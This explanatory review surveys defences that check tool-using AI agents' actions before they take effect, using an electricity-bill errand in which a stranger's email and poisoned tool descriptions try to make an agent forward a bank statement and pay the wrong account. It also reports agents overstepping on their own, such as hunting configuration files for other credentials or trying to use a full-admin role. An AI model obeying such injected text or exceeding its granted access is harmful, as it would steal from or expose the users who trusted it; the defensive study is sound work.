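# Plan commitment and verify-before-commit: runtime checks on the actions of tool-using AI agents

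## What these defences check, and against what

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can take actions on a user's behalf, such as searching a mailbox, editing files or moving money. As it works, it reads a lot of text that the user didn't write, some of which may contain instructions. The defences described here hold back a proposed action and compare it with something more trustworthy (the user's request, a plan made from that request, the record of steps so far, or a second run) before they *commit* it, which means letting it take effect. A *side effect* is a change an agent makes outside its own context, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file.

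Checks of this sort are now used outside research. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions of the company's coding agent, on most individual and team subscriptions, would send tool calls through an automatic classifier instead of asking a person to approve them.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's page for developers building on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a description and a schema for its arguments. The model's output may then contain a tool call, which is a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software extracts the arguments, runs the operation and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer without a tool call.

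Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The software appends each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. A single user message can set off hundreds of calls this way. This matters for security because every result becomes part of what the model reads next.

Take a small errand. A user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in the inbox and send the receipt to an accountant, whose address the user types into the request. The agent has four tools: `search_email`, `read_email`, `pay` and `send_email`. If all goes well, the *trace* (the ordered record of tool calls and their results) runs as follows:

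1. `search_email("electricity bill")` returns two messages.
2. `read_email`, on the message from the supplier, returns a bill for €84.20, payable to an account ending in 2210.
3. `pay(account 2210, €84.20)` returns a receipt.
4. `send_email(accountant, receipt)` returns a confirmation.

Steps 1 and 2 only read. Steps 3 and 4 have side effects, and neither is easy to undo.

The other message found in step 1 is from a stranger, and its subject line mentions new payment details for the electricity account. In the body, the stranger claims that the supplier has changed banks, that customers must now pay into an account ending in 4471, and that any assistant handling the bill should first forward the latest bank statement to an outside address for verification. Once the agent opens the message, the stranger's text is in the same prompt as the user's request.

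The message contains two instructions, and a defence can stop one without stopping the other. Forwarding the bank statement would add a call that the errand does not need, which would change the *control flow* (which tools the agent calls, and in what order). Swapping the account number would keep the same calls in the same order but change the *data flow* (which values reach the tools' arguments).

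### Two ways to a wrong action

The stranger's email is an *indirect prompt injection*: instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if they came from its user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way of telling instructions from data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) says the developer's instructions should rank first, then the operator's, then the user's, with anything from the environment last. Yet agent software typically feeds tool outputs back into the context without marking how far to trust them, so the agent treats the lowest-ranking source as an authority. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and names it as the root cause of indirect injection.

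Hostile text can reach an agent through the content it reads, such as emails, web pages, product reviews and shared notes. Less obviously, it can also arrive through the *tool stream*, meaning tool descriptions, return values and error messages. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as a tool description with a fake system rule that the agent must call this tool first, or an error message that presents a malicious "backup" tool as the standard fix. The attacker here is a compromised tool provider and needs no access to the user's inbox. In the electricity case, `pay` itself might return a message claiming that the transfer failed and that the agent should retry with account 4471.

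Most of this work assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker works only through what the agent retrieves, and cannot read or alter the model's weights. Lin and colleagues also assume that the agent's private memory can be trusted, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Chu describes attacks in which a document read in one session corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, and found no benchmark among those surveyed that tests for such attacks.

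The success rate of injected text varies widely by model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents available in July 2026. Anthropic reports that, with permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in the result. The testers had also tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so the figures describe attacks carried over from one model to another. They do not measure the success rate of an attacker who keeps adjusting an attack to the target agent.

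Agents also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges how far an action will reach, from "overeager" behaviour, where it understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would have approved. In the company's incident log, an agent asked to cancel "my job" picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In a later case, described in the August 2026 announcement, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full administrative control. Such overreach can be hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. If the electricity user's inbox also holds last quarter's bill, which has already been paid, an agent that pays it again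 does harm even though no message contains hostile text.

Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools on his weblog, also treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems, and worries more about injection. Anthropic lists one further cause, a misaligned model with a goal of its own. The cause makes relatively little difference to a check on actions, since the remedy in every case is to block the action.

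### Before, during and after

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, distinguishes three times at which an agent's behaviour can be verified. A check before execution can reject a plan before anything irreversible happens, but it requires the complete plan. A runtime check examines each action just before it executes, or at most a few steps ahead. This suits agents that work out their steps as they go, but it cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated. Analysis of the full trace afterwards is useful for audits and learning, but it comes too late to prevent harm. Fifteen of the studies verify behaviour before execution, eight at runtime and six afterwards; the rest have no defined time for verification.

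In the electricity errand, a check on the whole plan can confirm that the agent intends to make one payment and send one email to the accountant, but not that the account number is correct, because nobody has opened the bill yet. A check just before step 3 can include the account number. A review of the logs the next morning can cover the whole errand, but it comes too late to stop the payment.

An input filter scans tool results before they reach the model. It has to recognise an attack from its wording, even when the attacker has disguised it, and it can't catch errors the agent makes unprompted. A check before execution examines only a tool name and its arguments, which it compares with what the user asked for. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file telling it to post secret credentials to an outside address, and then tries to do so. The company's classifier receives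 the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the file. It can still block the action, because sending credentials to a stranger conflicts with the user's intent, whatever prompted it.

That blindness has a price, which Anthropic acknowledges: if the user never named a particular job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got it from a query or made it up. The electricity bill is an awkward case for just this reason. The user never stated an account number. A classifier that received only the request and the call `pay(account 4471, €84.20)` would have no means of knowing that the number came from the stranger's message and not from the supplier's. (Anthropic runs an input filter as well, so its design does not rest on this one check.)

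A check also has to run at a point where it can still block the action. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers. According to its documentation, the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response, so the application cannot block it. Bolin notes that in Codex the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. *Coverage* is the share of consequential actions and attack routes that a check can reach and judge. Gaps like these lower coverage regardless of how well the check judges the actions it does reach.

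### Fixing the plan, or checking each proposal

Under *plan commitment*, a planner (the component that writes the plan from the user's request) fixes what the agent may do before the agent reads any untrusted content, and software holds the agent to that plan. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, explain that text arriving after the plan is made cannot add a step to it, so in the electricity errand the bank statement stays where it is. They add that the data passing between steps remains exposed, so a call to `pay` that the plan allows can still contain account 4471. A fixed plan is also brittle. If the bill is missing from the inbox, or `pay` returns an unexpected error, the agent has no permitted next move unless someone has built in a way to re-plan. *Verify-before-commit*, a term from *VIGIL*, lets the agent explore and propose actions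 freely, and a verifier checks each proposal before it takes effect. (A verifier is the code or model that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead; Del Rosario and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a component that inspects the plan.) The agent can now look elsewhere for the missing bill, but safety depends on the verifier judging every consequential proposal correctly, and the verifier is often itself a language model that can misjudge or be fooled. The two approaches are easy to combine, and much of the engineering is deciding how much to fix in advance and how much to leave to the verifier.

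### What the numbers count

Papers on these defences report a handful of rates. The names are fairly standard and the definitions less so.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign utility | Tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks | All user tasks |
| Utility under attack | User tasks the agent completes while an attack is present | All pairs of user task and attack |
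| Attack success rate | Attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | All attack attempts |
| False-positive rate | Harmless actions, or harmless tasks, that a check flags | All harmless actions, or tasks |
| False-negative rate | Dangerous actions that a check lets through | All dangerous actions |

None of these measures means much alone. For example, an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested the models of 2024, the more capable ones were easier to attack. A likely reason is that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

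The unit matters when interpreting false-positive rates, because a check that rarely blocks a harmless action can still interrupt many tasks. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its internal traffic. If errors were independent, a session of 100 such actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

Many of the figures in this field come from two benchmarks. *AgentDojo* gives an agent 97 realistic user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, and pairs these with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, some aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and the others at stealing private data.

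*AgentDojo* includes a banking task similar to the electricity errand, in which the agent is asked to pay a bill stored in a file. One of the benchmark's attacker goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the environment to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. It has grown since 2024, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 combinations. *InjecAgent* is more limited. It starts after the agent has received the hostile text and covers only the next action or two, so it measures susceptibility without running the user's errand to the end.

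The scoring rules differ too, so attack success rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. In *AgentDojo*, utility under attack counts a case only if the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. An agent that paid the electricity bill correctly but also forwarded the bank statement would fail, though it would pass if only the user's task counted. The "safe success rate" in the review by Dantas and colleagues similarly requires the agent to complete the task correctly without violating any safety property on the way. Zhan and colleagues count a data theft as successful only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it out, and their headline rate excludes runs in which the model's output was unusable. If 12 of 100 attempts succeed and 40 produce unusable output, the rate is 12% over all attempts but 20% over the valid ones. *Who Is Your Agent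 Serving?* (2026) finds the same variety across a wider set of benchmarks, both in where the hostile content enters and in what counts as success.

Benchmarks also differ in whether third parties give the agent legitimate instructions, which matters especially for plan commitment. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes *helpful* third-party instructions and longer tasks that require planning along the way. A defence loses little by ignoring all outside instructions when none are legitimate, but real tasks often include legitimate ones. For example, an electricity bill is a third-party message with instructions to pay a certain sum into a certain account, and the user wants the agent to follow them.

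## Choosing what the agent commits to

The loosest form of plan commitment fixes only a list of tools in advance, while the tightest fixes a whole program and tracks where each value in it came from. Tighter commitments generally stop more attacks, but they need more information at the start, and the user's request often doesn't contain it, as with the supplier's account number in the electricity errand.

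### Tool lists and task rules

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that the executor, the component that carries out the plan, hold only the tool for its current step. An agent that has to calculate a total and then email it should have no access to the email tool while calculating. In the electricity errand, the agent would hold only `read_email` when it opens the stranger's message, so it couldn't forward the bank statement at that moment. But it gets `send_email` two steps later, when the stranger's text may still be in its context. A tool list also doesn't limit arguments, so it does nothing about account 4471.

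Even committing the agent only to a list of tools can reduce its utility. AgentDojo includes a filter that has the model choose the tools for a task before it reads any data. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran this filter on eight open-weight models. It reduced the attack success rate from 16.9% to 3.0%, but it also reduced benign utility from 47.2% to 32.7%.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, replace the list with rules written for each task. Before the agent calls any tool, its model takes the user's request and derives rules about which tools and commands the agent may run, which files it may touch and which network destinations it may contact. The user reviews these rules and can edit them. The operator can add baseline rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, which override anything the model or the user has written. For the electricity errand, the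 rules might look like this:

```
tools          allow  search_email, read_email, pay, send_email
               deny   shell commands
destinations   allow  the accountant's address
files          deny   stored credentials (operator's rule)
anything else  ask the user
```

Ordinary code compares each proposed call with the rules. It blocks the call if any part matches a deny rule, lets it through if every part matches an allow rule, and otherwise pauses the agent and asks the user. If the user doesn't answer in time, the code blocks the call. It also asks the user about commands that look disguised, for example with Base64 encoding.

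An attempt to forward the bank statement would therefore trigger a question, since the outside address is on neither list. A payment to account 4471 would not trigger one, because the rules cover tools, files and network destinations but not account numbers. The user could leave `pay` off the allow list so that every payment triggers a question, but would then have to notice a wrong account number.

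When Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with AgentDojo's attacks, none succeeded. This was a small improvement, because at most 3.1% had succeeded against any of the models without it. They also claim a perfect score on InjecAgent, but their results include a few successful attacks on two models. In the security tests, the software automatically refused every request for approval. A real user would grant some of them, so actual protection is probably somewhat weaker.

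The rules can only be as good as the model that writes them, which in this case is the agent's own. Progent, an earlier system, also has the model write a policy from the request, and updates it after each call. Xu and colleagues ran Progent on 15 open-weight models, and 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, with at least one success against each of 14 models. The same policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls (those with side effects) that agents attempted under attack, and benign utility fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Bigger models didn't help, and within the Qwen3 family the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. ClawGuard's user review might catch some bad rules, but only if the user reads them carefully before every task.

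### Committing to the writes

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, classifies tools with fixed code and doesn't let the model decide what is authorised. The code reads each tool's name, description and parameter list. It treats verbs such as "get" and "search" as signs of a reading tool, and verbs such as "send" and "pay" as signs of a writing tool. The agent can't use a tool that the code can't classify. Most of a writing tool's arguments, including recipients, accounts, amounts and object identifiers, count as *authority arguments*, which determine whom or what the call affects.

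A task runs as follows:

1. The planner reads the request and the tool descriptions, and lists up to ten calls. It copies each argument from the request or leaves a placeholder. The writes on this list are now final, and no later component can add, remove or reorder them.
2. A reader makes up to ten read-only calls to look things up. It can adapt to what it finds, but it can't visit a web address that the request doesn't contain.
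3. Code extracts candidate values for each placeholder from the results. For an authority argument, it discards every candidate that doesn't appear in the request. The model picks from what is left, or answers that nothing fits or that the user should decide. It can't type in a value of its own.
4. The model writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Before each write, the *Mediator*, which is also ordinary code, checks that the call has no unfilled placeholders, that its arguments fit the tool's parameter list, and that every authority argument exactly equals a value in the request. An amount of 1 doesn't pass just because the request mentions 100.

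The commitment for the electricity errand would be:

```
writes, in order   1. pay(account = ?, amount = ?)
                   2. send_email(to = the accountant's address, body = free text)
reads              up to ten read-only calls
authority values   only those in the user's request
```

The agent can't forward the bank statement to the stranger, because the only email on the list goes to the accountant. Accounts 2210 and 4471 both appear only in the inbox, so CapLite accepts neither the swapped account number nor the correct one and asks the user. This request for confirmation stops all remaining writes, so the receipt is delayed too.

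Xu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *write integrity*, which means that injected text can't add a write, and no write can use a recipient, account, amount or object that the user has neither stated nor confirmed. None of 13,935 attacks on the 15 models succeeded. Xu and colleagues also audited the logs of 25,452 runs. They recomputed the permitted tools and values from each request, outside the running agent, and compared them with every call the agent made. They found no violations. This is good evidence that the code does what its designers intended, but the audit wouldn't detect harm that the rules allow, because it applies the same rules as CapLite.

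The rules allow some harm. CapLite does not defend against one of AgentDojo's attacks, in which the attacker only asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its final answer. Injected text can also influence dates and the wording of messages. The Mediator checks whether a value appears in the request but ignores its role there, so if a user asked the agent to write to Anna and not to Ben, the Mediator would accept either as a recipient.

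CapLite reduced average benign utility from 59.4% to 28.1% and average utility under attack from 50.2% to 29.0%, compared with undefended agents. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor planning by small models. In 43% of the failed benign tasks, the planner had chosen the wrong writes or left some out. That explanation seems incomplete, because Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8% of the tasks without a defence and 27.8% with CapLite, so it could evidently do most of them when it was free to read before deciding. CapLite's plans also can't loop over records or branch on what the agent finds. Requests for confirmation account for another 8–12% of the failures, because nobody was there to answer them.

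Xu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the Mediator, 106 of 7,432 attacks on eight models succeeded, and benign utility rose by 5.6 points. When they kept the Mediator but let the planner add writes after reading, 53 attacks succeeded. In those cases, the user's request happened to contain the arguments for the action the attacker wanted. So checking the arguments isn't enough on its own, and the list of writes also has to be final before the agent starts reading.

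### A program that tracks its values

CaMeL, a 2025 design whose first author also led AgentDojo, commits the agent to a program. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it divides the work between two models. A *privileged* model turns the user's request into code and never sees the data that the code handles. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the code needs, but has no power to change the code. For the electricity errand, the code might be:

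```
found   = search_email("electricity bill")
texts   = [read_email(m) for m in found]
bill    = quarantined_model(texts, "account and amount of the current bill")
receipt = pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
send_email(accountant, receipt)
```

It would run like this:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the request. Nobody has opened an email yet.
2. An interpreter runs the two email lines. It attaches a tag to each result, which records where the data came from and who may receive it. (CaMeL's designers call these tags *capabilities*.)
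3. The quarantined model reads both messages and returns an account and an amount in a fixed format. The stranger's text may persuade it to return 4471, but can't make it send an email.
4. The interpreter tags the account and the amount with the origins of everything that went into them, which here includes the stranger's message.
5. Before calling `pay`, the interpreter compares these tags with a policy for that tool, and refuses the call if they don't comply.
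6. It does the same for `send_email`. The address came from the user, so the remaining issue is whether the accountant may receive the receipt.

Step 5 depends entirely on the policy. A policy that accepts any account number from the inbox lets the stranger get paid, while one that accepts only numbers from the user blocks the payment to the supplier as well. To tell the two apart, the policy has to treat senders differently, and the program has to extract the number from one message at a time so that the origins don't mix. People have to write these policies for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete.

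Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL's published code on their 15 models, with the same model in both roles. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single 2.6-billion-parameter model. But on eight of the models, more than 15% of runs ended without a program that ran, even after up to ten rounds of repair. On Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs failed this way. Benign utility averaged 24.9%, and a run used about 94,000 tokens, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 17,000 for CapLite.

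CaMeL's designers tested it mainly with large hosted models, so these figures are a poor guide to its utility with a strong model. They are more useful for understanding how it fails. A bad program usually makes the agent fail the task, whereas a bad policy written by the agent's model lets attacks through. With Gemma-4-12B, which could write programs reliably, CaMeL had higher utility under attack than CapLite (55.5% versus 42.0%).

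| Commitment | Who writes it | What its author may read | What is fixed | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool list | The developer or the agent's model | The request and tool descriptions | Which tools the agent may call | The order of calls and all arguments |
| Task rules (ClawGuard) | The agent's model, then the user; the operator adds baseline rules | The request | Permitted tools, files and destinations | The order of calls, other arguments, and whatever the user approves later |
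| Committed writes (CapLite) | The planner lists the writes; code derives the policy | The request and tool descriptions | The writes, their order, and the values that authority arguments may take | Lookups, dates, free text and the final answer |
| Program (CaMeL) | The privileged model writes the code; people write the tool policies | The request and tool descriptions | Every call, loop and branch, and a policy for each tool | The values that the quarantined model extracts, within the policies |

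Other designs commit to something in between. PlanGuard commits to a reference set of expected calls, VIGIL to a sketch of the task with invariants, and Soteria to a plan that it verifies first.

### Carrying a commitment across requests

Suppose the user asks the agent on Monday to find the electricity bill and save the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If Tuesday's planner can read everything the agent stored on Monday, the stranger's text still reaches it. Without access to any of that data, however, the planner has no record of the bill.

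SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, makes a new plan for each request and stores each result as a value, a security label and a short description. Tuesday's planner sees only the description, which covers the data's format, what the data represents and which request produced it. Monday's planner wrote that description before any tool had run, so the stranger had no influence on it. If Tuesday's plan needs the bill, it includes a step that retrieves the value during execution, with Monday's label still attached.

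Each label has a confidentiality level C (how sensitive the data is) and an integrity level I (how far to trust it). A value that depends on several sources is at least as sensitive as each of them and no more trusted than any of them. Data may flow from a source to a destination only if

C(source) ≤ C(destination) and I(destination) ≤ I(source).

The first condition keeps private data away from tools that shouldn't receive it, and the second keeps untrusted data out of tools that require trusted input. Steps inside a branch also take on the labels of the data that decides the branch, so if the plan branches on the content of an untrusted email, everything inside the branch counts as untrusted. SPA checks the whole plan this way before the first step runs. If the check fails, the task ends and the planner can't try again.

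With a strict policy for `pay`, the electricity errand would never start, because the payment tool requires trusted input and the account number comes from an email. Many of AgentDojo's tasks have the same problem. Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, and with the label check on, it rejected the plan in about 53% of runs. The check reduced benign utility from 53.0% to 29.0% and the attack success rate from 0.4% (four attacks out of 949) to zero.

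The attack in this test names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call, and a fixed plan already blocks extra calls. The attack is a weaker test of defenses against swapped values, the main reason for having labels. This may be why the labels don't look worthwhile on these numbers.

To test memory, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored a usable result, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the label check and 89.9% with it, so hiding the stored values from the planner did little damage. Showing them raised benign utility from 62.5% to 65.9% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. The small rise in attack success is weak evidence that stored text is safe to show because, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, their attack was not designed to plant delayed instructions.

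### What a fixed plan guarantees

A fixed plan is meant to stop later text from adding, removing or reordering actions, but it does so only if software refuses every call outside the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that looks up the user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The plan doesn't include fetching a web page, but if the model still has a web tool while it writes the summary, an instruction in the email can make it fetch the attacker's page with the account number in the URL.

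Dongol's standard for such agents is *relative security*. It compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. For any run r, let Sec(r) be the secrets in it, Act(r) the content the attacker supplied, and Obs(r) what the attacker saw. Two completed runs *leak* a pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if

Sec(r₁) = s₁, Sec(r₂) = s₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

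Two runs leak a pair of secrets if the attacker did the same thing in both and could still tell the secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair of secrets, two runs of the reference agent leak the same pair. The reference runs must start with the same memory and the same trusted inputs, but the attacker may send them different content.

The older standard of *noninterference* is stricter. It requires that nothing the attacker sees depend on the user's data, which would rule out many useful agents, such as an assistant that replies to meeting requests with the user's availability. This assistant satisfies relative security because the reference agent discloses the same information. An electricity agent that forwards the bank statement to the stranger violates relative security, because the reference agent would never forward it.

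Dongol proves that any plan meets the standard if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The machine-checked proof assumes that each injection contains a request for only one call and that the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. In the electricity errand, such a monitor would take away `pay` and `send_email` as soon as the agent opened an email, and the bill would go unpaid. This loss doesn't violate relative security, since the reference agent can't pay either, and even a monitor that refuses every call meets the standard.

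The standard also doesn't rule out harm that the plan itself permits. If the meeting assistant receives an email that isn't a meeting request but tells it to send the calendar, and it obeys, it is still secure under Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have got the calendar with a genuine request. If the email also gets it to send a password reset code, it is no longer secure, because no meeting request would have made it do that.

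More surprisingly, if a plan lets a stranger guess a secret and replies "right" or "wrong", an injection that reveals the whole secret at once passes the test, because for any two secrets, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol's stricter, *uniform* version of the definition rejects this agent by requiring the content sent to the reference agent to depend only on what the attacker sent to the real one, not on the secrets.

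The theft in the electricity errand falls outside the definition because the payment to account 4471 is a planned call with a wrong value, and it needn't reveal anything private to the stranger. Dongol excludes such hijacking, along with hostile tool descriptions and mistakes by the planner. If the planner planned to pay last quarter's bill again, the reference agent would also pay it again.

Dongol's test cases also show a gap in value tracking. In a model of CaMeL's normal mode, the plan sends a stranger either 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both values pass the tag check because they are harmless constants, but which one is sent can reveal private information. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values with the conditions they depend on, which should close this gap, but Dongol leaves the proof to future work.

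### Hostile tool descriptions

A planner may read hostile text before it makes a plan. It usually has to read tool descriptions to know which tools exist, and outside providers write many of them. Suppose a provider writes in the description of `pay` that an assistant must first send the latest bank statement to the provider's verification tool. The planner may put that call into the plan before anyone has opened an email. The executor then makes the call, and a check that compares calls with the plan passes it.

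Models are much worse at resisting poisoned tool descriptions than at resisting hostile emails. Using the MCPTox benchmark of such descriptions, Zhao and colleagues found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 9.6% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 35.6% with GPT-5.4 and 66.4% with DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest that an instruction in a tool description looks like a normal part of using the tool. These agents had no fixed plan, so the figures don't measure contaminated plans directly, but a planner uses the same kind of model to read the same descriptions. ClawGuard cut the rates to between zero and 16.4%, so roughly one attack in six still succeeded on the weakest model.

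CapLite trusts the tool descriptions and derives its policy from them, so a hostile tool described as a lookup tool would pass as one. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions from the planner, an idea from an earlier system called ACE. A model first invents the tools it would need, using only the user's request. The planner writes a plan with these imaginary tools, and a separate step then matches them to the installed ones. In Girrens and Wang's tests, about 75% of runs failed at the matching step, and benign utility without the label check was 14.1%, compared with 53.0% in the ordinary mode. Better matching might recover some of the lost utility.

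For now, most developers are probably better off reviewing the descriptions once and freezing them, so a provider can't change them later. ClawGuard does something similar for skill files, which are packaged instructions that extend an agent. It uses a model to evaluate each file before its first use and again whenever the content changes.

### Matching the form to the task

The choice depends mainly on where the important values come from. If the user's request states every recipient, amount and object, committed writes give a strong guarantee and the agent rarely needs to ask the user anything. If some of the values are in documents, as in the electricity errand, the developer has to decide which documents to trust or let the user confirm the values. For the errand, the agent could look up the supplier's account in a list of payees the user has already approved, and ask only if the bill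 gives a different number. The account then comes from a trusted source, and the stranger's message can at most cause the agent to ask the user a question.

When the agent asks the user for approval, it should show the exact call. Dongol compares an agent whose user approves the use of a tool with one whose user approves a particular message. In the first case, an injected call can use up the approval before the planned call does. In the second, only the approved message can go out, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something from when it is sent. If the agent works overnight with no one there to answer, asking for approval has the same effect as refusing the call.

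Tasks that involve loops or decisions, such as paying every overdue bill in a folder, need something closer to CaMeL's program and a model that can write one reliably. With a small model, committed writes are safer and much cheaper to run, but many tasks go unfinished. Whichever form the developer chooses, an agent that remembers things between requests should also store where each one came from.

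Some tasks don't allow much commitment. An agent investigating why a payment failed can't know its third step until it has seen the result of the second. Zhao and colleagues consider CaMeL incompatible with such open-ended work. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a compromise in which a fixed plan sets the main stages and a freer agent works out the details within each one, ideally with only the tools for that stage. Task rules can still be used for this kind of work, but they leave most arguments open, so the agent's safety depends mainly on how well the software checks each call.

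## Checking each tool call against the plan

Real calls rarely match a plan word for word, so most of the difficulty in enforcing one lies in deciding which differences matter.

### One channel for every call

A check is useful only if the agent cannot act without passing it. In the usual arrangement, the model proposes calls, a gate approves or rejects them, and an executor behind the gate holds the passwords and keys. So the agent in the electricity errand would have no banking credentials. Even if the stranger's email took it over completely, it could only propose a payment for the gate to check.

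He and Yu (2026) design a gate for agents that change databases in *When AI Agents Commit*. Their proofs assume that everything the agent reads and every effect it produces passes through trusted software, and they don't cover side effects that bypass the gate.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate that developers can add to existing agents built in any of 14 frameworks. The gate patches the client library through which the agent communicates with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the patched library suspends execution and sends the tool's name and arguments to a server, which returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call waits until a person reviews it, and meanwhile the agent runs no tools and makes no further model calls. Across 1,000 calls on a local deployment, interception added a median delay of 8.3 ms, which is negligible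 next to the second or more a model takes to respond.

AEGIS searches each call's arguments for 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as SQL injection, rather than comparing the call with a plan. It lets through whatever it rates as low or medium risk. It blocked all 48 attacks in its designers' own test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of them database queries with an OR condition. But such patterns can't distinguish a transfer to account 4471 from one to account 2210, because both have the same form. AEGIS also works inside the client library, so it misses any call the agent makes by another route and is easier to get around than a gate placed directly in front of the tools.

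A gate also needs a default for calls that no rule covers. AEGIS allows them unless something looks dangerous. A gate that has a plan can refuse them, because the plan lists what the task should need. The gate should also refuse a call when the check itself breaks. In He and Yu's design, for example, any failure during validation cancels the change.

### PlanGuard's two stages

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, refuse unlisted tools outright and treat unexpected arguments more leniently. Before the agent acts, a separate planner reads the user's request I and the tool definitions T, and nothing else. It produces a reference set of actions

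S = P(I, T) = {a₁, a₂, …, aₖ},

where each action consists of a tool name and its arguments. The agent doesn't have to follow this list and works out its steps in the ordinary way. PlanGuard captures each call before it runs, along with the reasoning that the agent wrote just before it, and then does the following:

1. If the tool and all its arguments exactly match an action in S, the call runs.
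2. If no action in S uses that tool, PlanGuard blocks the call.
3. If S contains the tool but with different arguments, a model called the *intent verifier* receives the request, S, the call and the agent's reasoning. It judges whether the difference is harmless. If so, the call runs, and otherwise PlanGuard blocks it.

The first two rules only compare strings. The third exists because two model runs seldom write an argument the same way. Gong and Deng give the example of a date that the planner writes as "last_week" and the agent writes as "lastweek".

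For the electricity errand, the planner might produce this set, with question marks for values that the request doesn't contain:

```
search_email("electricity bill")
read_email(?)
pay(account = ?, amount = ?)
send_email(to = the accountant's address, body = ?)
```

The agent's possible calls would then fare as follows:

| Proposed call | String comparison | Question for the intent verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
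| `search_email("electricity bill")` | Exact match, runs | None |
| `read_email(supplier's message)` | Listed tool, new argument | Does the errand require opening this message? |
| `search_email("bank statement")` | Listed tool, new argument | Does the errand require a bank statement? |
| `send_email(outside address, statement)` | Listed tool, new arguments | Did the user want this person to receive this document? |
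| `pay(2210, €84.20)` | Listed tool, new arguments | Is this the supplier's account? |
| `pay(4471, €84.20)` | Listed tool, new arguments | Is this the supplier's account? |
| `send_email(accountant, receipt)` | Listed tool, new body | Is this the receipt? |

The rule against unlisted tools never applies here, because the errand needs all four of the agent's tools. If the agent had a tool for deleting emails, and the stranger told it to delete the evidence, PlanGuard would block that call without consulting a model. But forwarding the bank statement uses a tool on the list, so only the intent verifier can stop it. The verifier probably would, since the user named the accountant as the recipient and never mentioned a statement. Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard can't reliably check values that the request doesn't contain, such as those in the payments.

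S also doesn't record the order of the calls or how often each may run. If the user had typed the account and amount into the request, the agent could make the same payment twice, and both calls would match S exactly. A developer could fix this by having the gate remove each write from S once it has run. PlanGuard also applies the same rules to lookups as to side effects, so it blocks a harmless lookup if the planner didn't foresee the need for that tool. CapLite avoids this by letting the agent choose its read-only calls as it goes.

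### What the InjecAgent test measured

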